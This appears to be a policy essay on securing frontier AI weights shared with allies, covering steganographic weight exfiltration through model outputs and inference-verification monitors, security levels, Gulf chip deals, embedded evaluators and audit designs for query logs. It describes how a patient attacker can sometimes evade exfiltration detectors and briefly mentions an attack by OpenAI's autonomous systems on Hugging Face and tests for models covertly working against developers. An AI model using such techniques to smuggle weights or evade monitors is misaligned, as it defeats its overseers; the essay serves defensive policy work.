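
A thief who controls the server can hide stolen weights in the model's answers instead of sending a suspicious file. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding information in innocent-looking data. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the thief can encode data in those choices while the text still reads normally. Defenders can't block this completely without also blocking the answers.

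A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the weights, the question and the seed can repeat the process and should get the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses this repeatability to catch a dishonest server. A second, trusted server reruns the question and checks for tokens that the model should not have picked.

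Even servers that run the model correctly can produce slightly different outputs, because chips round numbers differently and the rounding can decide a near-tie between two words. The checker therefore has to estimate how likely each difference is to be innocent. On one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information that a thief could hide in the output by more than 99.5%. With that reduction, stealing a one-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

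Two hundred days falls within the June 2026 estimates of America's lead over China, so a thief who needed that long would get a model that rivals could nearly match by then.

The two defences multiply. If a one-megabit limit imposes 93 days and the thief can use only 0.5% of the connection, the theft takes

93 ÷ 0.005 = 18,600 days

or about 51 years. At ten megabits a second it takes about five. This assumes that the result holds for models far larger than those in the experiment, which had between 3 billion and 30 billion weights.

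A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found that on the four models tested, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that did not match the rerun. With the earlier thresholds and an alarm set to go off at the first token rated dangerous, nearly every honest series of answers triggered a false alarm. Each false alarm would mean wrongly accusing an ally of theft, and a partner accused repeatedly would want the monitor removed.

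Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, 1% in the tests. It caught one kind of attacker after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A better-informed and more patient attacker sometimes escaped notice for all 250 answers in the test. They conclude that limiting leaks to such a slow rate could delay the theft of a whole model but would not protect small secrets, which include decryption keys.

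Warr, who worked on both studies, is at Anthropic, and both studies take the perspective of the company that owns the weights. If the model runs in a partner's data centre and the supplier runs the trusted server on its own premises, the server needs the partner's questions and answers, so the partner loses the secrecy it wanted a local copy for. If the server runs in the partner's building, it holds a second copy of the weights and needs its own seal. A compromise would be to rerun a small random sample of answers inside the building and report only the number of mismatches to the supplier. The partner would keep its questions private, but the supplier would wait longer for evidence.

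### How much security is enough

Suppliers and partners need a common scale for security, and most discussions use the one in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck with moderate effort |
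| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of those institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's wording is more cautious for SL5 than for the other levels. It asks only that someone could plausibly claim such protection.

Later work has mostly tried to turn the upper levels into measures that engineers can build or auditors can check. Rinberg and colleagues present their method as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as a foundation for SL5. In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Federal agencies must already follow that catalogue, so an allied ministry could compare its own controls with a list that American officials know well.

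RAND's scale has to be applied with care when the model is abroad, because RAND wrote it for organisations that protect their own models in buildings they run. With sealed hosting, the supplier needs two ratings, one for how well the site resists outsiders and one for how well the seal resists the partner. A careful partner may well reach SL4 on the first. If the partner has a first-rate intelligence service, the second has to be SL4 or SL5 as well, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a seal that strong against an opponent that already has the hardware.

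The security of a partner's data centre should be compared with the supplier's own, which isn't perfect either. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reports that on 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty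 rules, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

No one has reported that either company lost its weights. That fits with keeping weights on separate, better-guarded systems, although in both cases the evidence comes mainly from the company itself. The incidents still matter to partners because a hostile service could use an allied agency's contact details to choose targets, and an executive meeting might well cover which governments will get the next model. A supplier that demands SL4 from an ally should be able to show what level its own systems meet.

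### What the Gulf agreements cover

The largest American AI projects abroad are in the Gulf, and the best-known attempt to set terms for one is the agreement between Microsoft and G42. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although they are the only parties to it. Each company gave security assurances to its own government. At the time, no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology.

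In a November 2025 account of its UAE investments, Microsoft describes the agreement as binding and says it was drawn up in close consultation with both governments. Both companies must meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seize assets in many countries without going through the UAE's courts. Fines are a reasonable remedy for a careless customer check, but they would be poor compensation for stolen weights, which no court can retrieve.

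Smith said in 2024 that a second phase of the deal, which had no firm timetable, might include exporting weights. The Commerce Department would have had to approve any such export. The companies did not publish their safeguards.

More is known about the chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the first licence, approved in September 2024, covered a data centre that Microsoft operates. Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties, and anyone working for an organisation based in China. It also could not let anyone use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Under that and other early licences, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE, and in September 2025 it received permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

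Microsoft uses chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A chip needs a model's weights in its memory to run the model, so the weights of some frontier models have probably been in the UAE since 2025. Microsoft does not say whether the weights are there or how it protects them.

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the US attended the launch of a much bigger project, a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, starting with one. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a framework between the two governments, which the Microsoft agreement had lacked, and a group of investors led by G42 with American partners.

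In July 2026 the United States went further and let the UAE's government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without individual licences (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The agencies' approval does not cover government-owned companies. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, are on the approved list but must reapply to stay on it if they do not become American companies by 6 April 2027. *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the American companies that can supply their Emirati subsidiaries without individual licences.

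The deadline for G42 is an unusual demand because it would bring the partner's leading AI company under the supplier's law. That is a more thorough form of the hierarchy Walsh described than placing a few officers in an ally's offices.

The deal with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026, follows the same pattern. In the title of the announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The announcement does not mention weights, but the terms include rules on physical and remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

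Four days earlier, BIS had removed model weights from its control list through a rule that formally deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same rule tightens control of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The threshold given by Morrison Foerster is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

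| Arrangement | Public terms on chips | Public terms on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024–25 | Amounts, barred staff and barred training customers | A possible second phase; no published safeguards |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved recipients and a deadline for G42 and Core42 | None |
| Qatar deal, November 2026 | Numbers, operators, access rules and monitoring | None |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Licences for sites that serve certain foreign companies | Deletes the control category |

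Concentrating on chips makes some sense. They are scarce, they take up space, and officials can count them, while the few American companies that own the best weights have every reason to guard them. BIS can also still stop a particular transfer by letter, as it did with Fable 5. But a weight leak can't be reversed, whereas officials can stop selling chips to a partner that misbehaves, and the chips it already has will become outdated. A partner can learn from these documents how many chips it may have, but not whether it may host a frontier model or what seal the supplier would require.

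The Gulf states have also mostly agreed to hosting by American operators rather than sealed hosting. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators, and Microsoft runs the UAE site that received the first licence. With American operators, the supplier depends less on cryptography because its own people control access to the building. The partner gets shorter delays, jobs and some protection against a cut cable, but little protection against a dispute with Washington, because an American operator has to obey an American order wherever its servers are.

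Neither encryption nor American ownership removes the danger of war. The UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus after the war with Iran prompted a rethink of how and where to build critical infrastructure, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Spreading the servers over several smaller sites would make them harder to destroy, but it would also give the supplier more sites to guard.

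## Liaison officers and embedded inspectors

Attestation reports and network taps record only what engineers designed them to record. A person who works in the building can notice other changes, such as a column missing from a monthly report or a team that has stopped inviting outsiders to its meetings. Allies have posted people to each other's headquarters for decades, partly for this reason. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside its offices, though none of them represents an ally.

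### What a person on site adds

An insider can compare what an organisation knows with what it publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private estimate was just below 2, that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

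Embedded inspectors can also see how people behave around a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures and norms as on the model, for example on whether the developer monitors every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Tests of a finished model also come too late for some problems. They could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

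An officer who represents a government can also settle disputes early. Public accusations damage relations between partners that share secrets, but a liaison officer can tell the home government in private that the host is being evasive, or that a delay is innocent. Both governments have usually dealt with the officer for long enough to know how far to trust the officer's judgement. In June 2026 an allied officer at Anthropic could have asked what flaw the company and the Commerce Department were arguing about and whether allied networks were in danger, but could not have restored anyone's access.

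### Liaison officers, exchange officers and inspectors

A liaison officer represents the sending state and sees only what the host releases. An exchange officer fills a job in the host's organisation and takes orders from the host's managers. An inspector has a right to look, usually under a treaty or statute.

Exchange officers often have the most access but may report the least back to their own government, because they work for the host during the exchange. Inspectors can insist on seeing a room, but people tend to prepare it before they arrive. Inspectors also need some consent. A state can reject an individual inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the agency's board can take up repeated refusals that obstruct its work.

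The UKUSA partners used both liaison and exchange. Their agreement normally gave liaison officers unrestricted access to the parts of the other side's agencies that produced communications intelligence, except those holding material the host was not exchanging. The host also chose whom the officers should approach with questions. The senior American liaison officer in London became known as SUSLO, and the senior British one in Washington as SUKLO.

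The National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, also place staff, called integrees, in each other's ordinary teams. A British integree at the NSA works under the NSA director's control and follows American rules on whom the agency may spy on. An integree may have helped to write a program, while a liaison officer who asks about it gets an answer that someone has cleared. Exchanging integrees suits agencies that both have skilled people to lend. Most governments that want Mythos have few engineers whose skills Anthropic would value, so they are more likely to get a liaison post than an exchange.

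### The Polaris project officers

In the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, the United States agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched missiles. Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself, so equipment from the two countries had to fit together.

Each government named a project officer with direct authority over its side of the work. Each project officer posted representatives to the other's office, where they could act on the project officer's behalf within agreed limits. A Joint Steering Task Group met about every three months, alternating between the two countries, and the local project officer chaired the meeting. Its members could include scientists and industrialists as well as officials. The group advised on matters such as changes to equipment and how the two countries' parts would connect, but the project officers made the decisions.

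The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in June 1968, roughly on schedule. Liaison was only part of the reason, since the project also had money and strong political backing. But the governments thought well enough of the liaison arrangements to keep them when Britain bought the Trident missile in the 1980s.

A quarterly meeting would be too slow for a model that its developer changes every few weeks. The posted representatives are the more useful precedent, because they could raise a problem the same day with someone authorized to fix it.

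### The letter that limits what an officer hears

Under US Department of Defense rules, a disclosure official issues a Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter before anyone shares secrets with a foreign liaison officer. The letter sets the highest classification and the categories of information that the host's staff may share. It also specifies what they must withhold and whether they may share information in conversation, by showing it or by handing over documents. A contact officer handles the visitor's requests and makes sure colleagues know the limits.

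The rules bar a liaison officer, who speaks for the sending government, from doing the host's official work. An exchange officer does that work but may not speak for the sending government. Without this separation, a government could learn through an officer's daily job what the host had refused to release to it.

US Army rules also forbid staff to disclose the letter's contents to foreign representatives. An officer who gets no answer therefore can't tell whether the letter forbids an answer or the colleague doesn't know it. The secrecy means the United States doesn't have to defend each limit, but makes it harder for the officer to notice what information is missing.

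### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

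The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

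OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

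Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
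| Publication | Its own findings, with no veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

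The tightest limits are on conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing", and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its rules still restrict the unplanned conversations that a person on site is best placed to have.

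Anthropic's terms allow more access, but in the first major result under them, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

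Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had seen less that Anthropic might want to redact. Deeper access gives outside reviewers better grounds for their conclusions but leaves the public less able to check them. An allied government could avoid this trade-off by having its own cleared officer read the redacted pages.

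### Bank examiners and the power to insist

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, and the comparison fits the team's daily work. Resident examiners are government officials who work inside large banks, where they read internal records and question staff throughout the year rather than during an annual inspection.

By the strict definition, METR's staff are closer to invited guests than to inspectors because they lack an inspector's authority. American law entitles bank examiners to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to have it there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

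They also don't represent a foreign state, and neither do OpenAI's assessors. METR is funded by donations, is partnering with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but none of this lets the British government or the EU tell METR's staff what to look for. An ally can read METR's published reports, as anyone can. Governments may get a larger role, because Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how they could support embedded evaluators.

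### A specimen mandate

Suppose an ally uses Mythos 5 remotely and also hosts a sealed copy of another American model. The ally sends an officer to the developer, and the United States sends one to the ally's data centre. The two officers could work on these terms.

| Term | Ally's officer at the developer | US officer at the ally's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The ally vets the officer and the United States accepts the result | The United States vets the officer and the ally accepts the result |
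| Systems seen | Records of the ally's own accounts, changes to safeguards, and incidents that affect the ally | Attestation logs, repair and visitor records, and the outside of the sealed servers |
| Never seen | Weights, training methods and other customers' data | The ally's questions and the model's answers |
| Duty to report | Monthly, and the same day if access may change or someone has misused the ally's data | Monthly, and the same day if someone breaks a seal or a server restarts without explanation |
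| Redaction | The developer may withhold listed kinds of information but must record each refusal | The ally may do the same |
| Recall | Either government may remove the person, and a successor arrives within 30 days | The same |

Each sending government pays its own officer, who does no work for the host. Both officers receive a copy of the document that limits what they may see, which is not the US Army's practice. They can then tell their governments that the host has withheld information, what kind it was and whether it mattered to their conclusions. METR and Transluce have a similar right to tell the public about withheld information.

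Employees at either site may talk to the officer about anything on the permitted list without asking first. Apollo's rule on confirmation makes some sense for a public report, since a company should be able to correct a misunderstanding. In a private report to a government, the officer can instead label unconfirmed information as hearsay.

For example, the developer's March report might list 400 requests from the ally's defence ministry that the developer's classifiers sent to a weaker model, while the April report leaves out that column. The liaison officer would ask the developer's contact person, who might explain that the figures have moved to another table. If the developer refuses to answer, the refusal goes on record and the liaison officer takes the dispute to two project officers, one from each government. They have five working days to settle it, and a cleared official from each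 side may read the disputed page. The developer therefore doesn't have the last word on its redactions, whereas Anthropic does in its arrangement with METR.

The American government would also have to authorise the officer's access in writing, because its export rules apply to foreigners even inside the developer's offices. Without that authorisation, an order like Lutnick's could shut the officer out when the ally most needed a report.

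### Capture, espionage and trade secrets

Capture means that inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Legal powers don't solve the problem. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London, although scores of regulators worked inside the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of regular reports for months, and that its main regulator had not pressed for them. Examiners are placed on site to catch such omissions, and these examiners failed to do so.

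A liaison officer is less exposed to pressure from the developer than METR in one way, because the officer's own government controls their pay and promotion. Limiting postings to about three years would also help, though each change of officer loses some of the trust that makes the role useful. A harder problem is that the officer's own ministry, if it depends on Mythos, may not want to hear that the developer is mishandling its data, since a complaint could put its access at risk. Sending copies of the officer's reports to a parliamentary committee with security clearance would make them harder to suppress.

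A famous case behind the espionage objection is that of Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who represented British intelligence in Washington from 1949 to 1951. There he learned that American codebreakers were close to identifying Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, and he helped get a warning to him. Maclean fled, the CIA made clear that it would no longer work with Philby, and London recalled Philby. The two countries kept exchanging intelligence, so the specimen mandate lets a government remove a person without closing the post.

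Attackers can also target outside inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive and called both incidents near-misses. Its team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's equipment, and an allied officer should likewise use the host company's equipment and carry no files out.

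An officer cannot memorise terabytes of weights but may be able to remember a training method that fits in a few sentences. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuge designs partly by translating documents for a Dutch firm, and took that knowledge to Pakistan. The mandate therefore bars access to training methods as strictly as access to weights, even though this leaves the officer unable to judge how the developer made the model.

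Developers will worry most about trade secrets when the ally has an AI company of its own. The centrifuge treaties dealt with a similar rivalry by letting Areva own half the manufacturer without seeing its designs. An officer could promise not to join or advise a competitor for two years after the posting, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a public report, but an ally whose networks are at risk needs the warning at once.

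The developer may still refuse to admit a foreign official, even if the two governments have agreed to the post. The supplier state could make the post a condition of the developer's government contracts, or the ally could write it into its own contract for the model. A large customer could probably insist on such a clause, but a small one might have to share an officer with its neighbours.

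## Audits and monitoring of how a model is used

A liaison officer can notice that a column is missing from a report, but cannot follow what thousands of people do with a model each day. Arms exporters have a similar problem with missiles and night-vision goggles, because a buyer may keep them for decades in places the seller rarely visits. The United States runs two end-use monitoring programmes to check that recipients use exported goods where and how they promised.

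### What the recipient of a weapon promises

Under DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring*, a government that receives American weapons promises to use them only for their intended purpose and not to pass them to anyone outside its own service without written American consent. It also promises to protect them about as well as the United States does and to let American officials observe how it uses them.

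The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales, in which a foreign buyer deals directly with an American company. Officials compare the names on licence applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities, and a match can prompt a check. Embassy staff then find out whether the buyer exists, ordered the goods and can store them safely, either before the department grants a licence or after the goods arrive. If the results are unsatisfactory, the department can refuse the licence, remove a company from the licence, add a name to the watch list or refer the case to its enforcement office.

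The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms sales and gifts between governments. American officers at the embassy must record at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. Some weapons get closer attention because they contain sensitive technology or could easily be carried and hidden by a terrorist. American inspectors certify the storage site before these weapons are delivered, and officers count them by serial number every year.

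DSCA also sends teams on scheduled visits, which end in a rating from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". The partner learns at least 15 days ahead which items the team wants to see at each site, so these visits are better at detecting neglect than deception. When intelligence or other information suggests misuse, DSCA's director can order a focused check. Suspected violations go to the State Department.

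### What the checks find

In the 2025 fiscal year the State Department began more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The department judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before. The unfavourable rate was 22% in Europe and 50% in South and Central Asia.

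Officials pick cases that already look doubtful, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of American arms exports go astray. Most unfavourable checks also left officials unsure of what had happened. The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025, in 55 cases, was that somebody refused to cooperate. In 2022, 67 of 226 closed checks were unfavourable, but Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report* records no documented diversion and only three unauthorised retransfers.

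After the war in Ukraine began, far more weapons there required close monitoring than the US embassy's staff could count. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of closely monitored weapons in Ukraine (59%) as of 2 June 2023. In a sample of 303 items, 192 were overdue that April. American staff had counted 15 of the 303 in Ukraine and 47 in a neighbouring country, while Ukrainian forces had counted 73. The evaluators blamed a shortage of staff, limits on travel inside Ukraine, a badly kept database, and the lack of any procedure for war zones until December 2022. An overdue inventory meant only that nobody had checked the weapons on time, and the evaluators did not investigate whether anyone had diverted them.

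The new procedure let Ukrainian forces count the weapons themselves with barcode scanners, every three months for most types, and required them to report losses within four days. The share of items overdue fell from 87% in February 2023 to 60% in June. After the evaluation, the Army, the Air Force and DSCA agreed to record serial numbers before shipment and to fill the gaps in the database. DSCA rejected two other proposals about who should enter the scanner data and when recounts are due. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and monitoring.

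By June 2026 the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of weapons in Ukraine, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). That conclusion relies on Ukraine's own reports of its losses, and weapons that Russian troops capture in battle don't count as diverted. A supplier of AI models should define a breach more broadly, because stolen weights are as dangerous as weights that the partner gave away.

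Monitoring also slipped in Israel, a much older customer. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon had records for 69% of closely monitored items there before the war in Gaza and 44% in November 2024. In-person inspections fall behind when a war begins, which is when weapons are most likely to go missing.

Even a perfect inventory shows only where a weapon is, not how its owner has used it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that the Pentagon's checks were not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined more than 150 possible violations that the Pentagon was tracking. News stories and social media had revealed 12 of them, partners had reported 15, and visits by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency had uncovered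 four. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It had no required steps or deadlines for investigating the others, and could not show that it had decided whether it had to report them to Congress.

### From serial numbers to queries

With remote access, a supplier can see how its partner uses the model, whereas arms inspectors usually can't see how weapons are used. The supplier can check users' identities, log their queries, screen the queries with classifiers and limit their number.

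An identity check like the one in OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity researchers confirms who opened an account but not who is using it, so an allied agency should give each user a personal hardware key and forbid sharing it. Hurel and colleagues base their safeguards for outside evaluators partly on giving people only the access their task requires, for a limited time. Old accounts are also a risk when allies share access, so an ally's accounts could expire when each project ends.

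A useful log entry records the user, the time, the question, the answer, the model version and which safeguards were on. The supplier and the partner also have to agree how long to keep the logs. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule suits a company that wants to catch abuse quickly, but it would leave an annual auditor with only the last month of logs.

Classifiers can read every query, which people cannot. They also raise many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose that one query in a thousand breaks the terms, and that a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 queries, it flags 99 of the 100 breaches and 999 innocent queries, so only

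99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

of the alarms are real. A vetted cyber agency would do worse than this, because much of its permitted work looks like an attack.

A supplier can limit how many queries an ally sends without reading any of them. Such limits are a good defence against distillation, which takes many queries, but they can't stop a single request for a working exploit. Query counts alone can still reveal sensitive information. If an ally's cyber agency sends ten times its usual number of queries one night, the supplier can guess that someone is attacking the ally's networks.

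### What a log gives away

The log that shows an ally has used a model properly also reveals to the supplier what the ally's security services are working on. Suppose a counterintelligence service finds unfamiliar spying software in its country's foreign ministry and asks Mythos to reverse-engineer it. The log then shows which ministry the spies had entered, what the service has discovered and how much it understands. If the software belongs to an American agency, the US government could learn that its operation has failed before the ally has decided whether to complain. A missile inventory reveals much less because it lists numbers and locations but not targets.

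Removing users' names from the log would help very little, because their questions would still reveal what they are working on. A promise by the developer not to read the log would help more, but American authorities can compel a company to hand over records it holds. The partner would therefore be safest if the developer never received the log.

But the partner also needs a record of how it used the model. If a third country accuses it of using an American model for an attack, a trustworthy log may be the only way to clear its name.

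### Four audit designs

| Design | What the supplier learns | What the partner learns | How the partner can cheat | How the supplier can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reads everything | Every question and answer | Only what the supplier reports | Split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions | Pass the contents to its intelligence services |
| Partner monitors itself | A summary, and breaches that the partner admits | Everything in the log | Leave breaches out of the summary | Claim to have secret evidence of a breach |
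| Joint cell reads samples | The sampled entries, through its own officer | Everything in the log, and which entries worried the supplier | Delete entries, or pad the log with harmless ones | Have its officer report the partner's secrets |
| Sealed log with random challenges | The number of entries, and the result for each one challenged | Everything in the log, and which entries the supplier challenged | Keep a query out of the log before sealing it | Steer the challenges towards subjects that interest it |

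The United States already lets some partners monitor themselves when it shares some of its most sensitive exports. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand carry out their own checks on the American cryptographic equipment they receive, under their own rules. They have a strong reason to be honest, since a lost device could expose their own messages as well as America's. That incentive is weaker with a model, because a partner that secretly uses Mythos to break into a rival's network gains from the breach, at least until someone discovers it.

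In a joint cell, a cleared officer from each country would read a random selection of entries together in the partner's building. The supplier's officer could report only whether an entry complied with the terms, broke them or needed discussion. That officer would still remember what they had read, so the partner would have to trust them roughly as far as the UKUSA countries trust the staff they lend each other. Few of the governments that want Mythos have that kind of relationship with Washington.

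In a sealed log, the partner's system encrypts each entry and sends the supplier only its hash, or fingerprint. The system first adds random characters to each entry so that the supplier can't guess a question and test the guess against the fingerprint. At the end of the month, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a fingerprint of it. After both fingerprints have arrived, both sides reveal their numbers, which together determine which entries the partner must open. Neither side can steer the choice, as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as a failed audit.

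The partner opens the chosen entries to a reviewer whom both sides accept, or to a program on a sealed machine that reports only pass or fail. An entry that doesn't match its fingerprint has changed since the partner sealed it. The cryptography is standard. Judging the entries is harder to automate, because a program has to classify a request to test a power company's network as defence or preparation for an attack, and the answer may depend on a contract that isn't in the log.

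### How many entries to read

Suppose that one query in a thousand breaks the terms. A randomly chosen entry is innocent with probability 0.999, so the chance that 3,000 such entries are all innocent is

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

which leaves a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. Reading 1,000 entries gives a 63% chance. The length of the log hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, so an audit of a large agency need not take longer than an audit of a small one. At two minutes an entry, 3,000 entries would take one person 100 hours.

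The 95% chance of finding a breach assumes that the reader recognises every breach. If the reader misses half of them, the chance falls to 78%. A partner can also pad the log. If a script asks nine harmless questions for every real one, the breach rate drops to one in 10,000 and the chance of finding a breach to 26%. Auditors can respond by choosing users or projects at random and reading a batch of entries from each.

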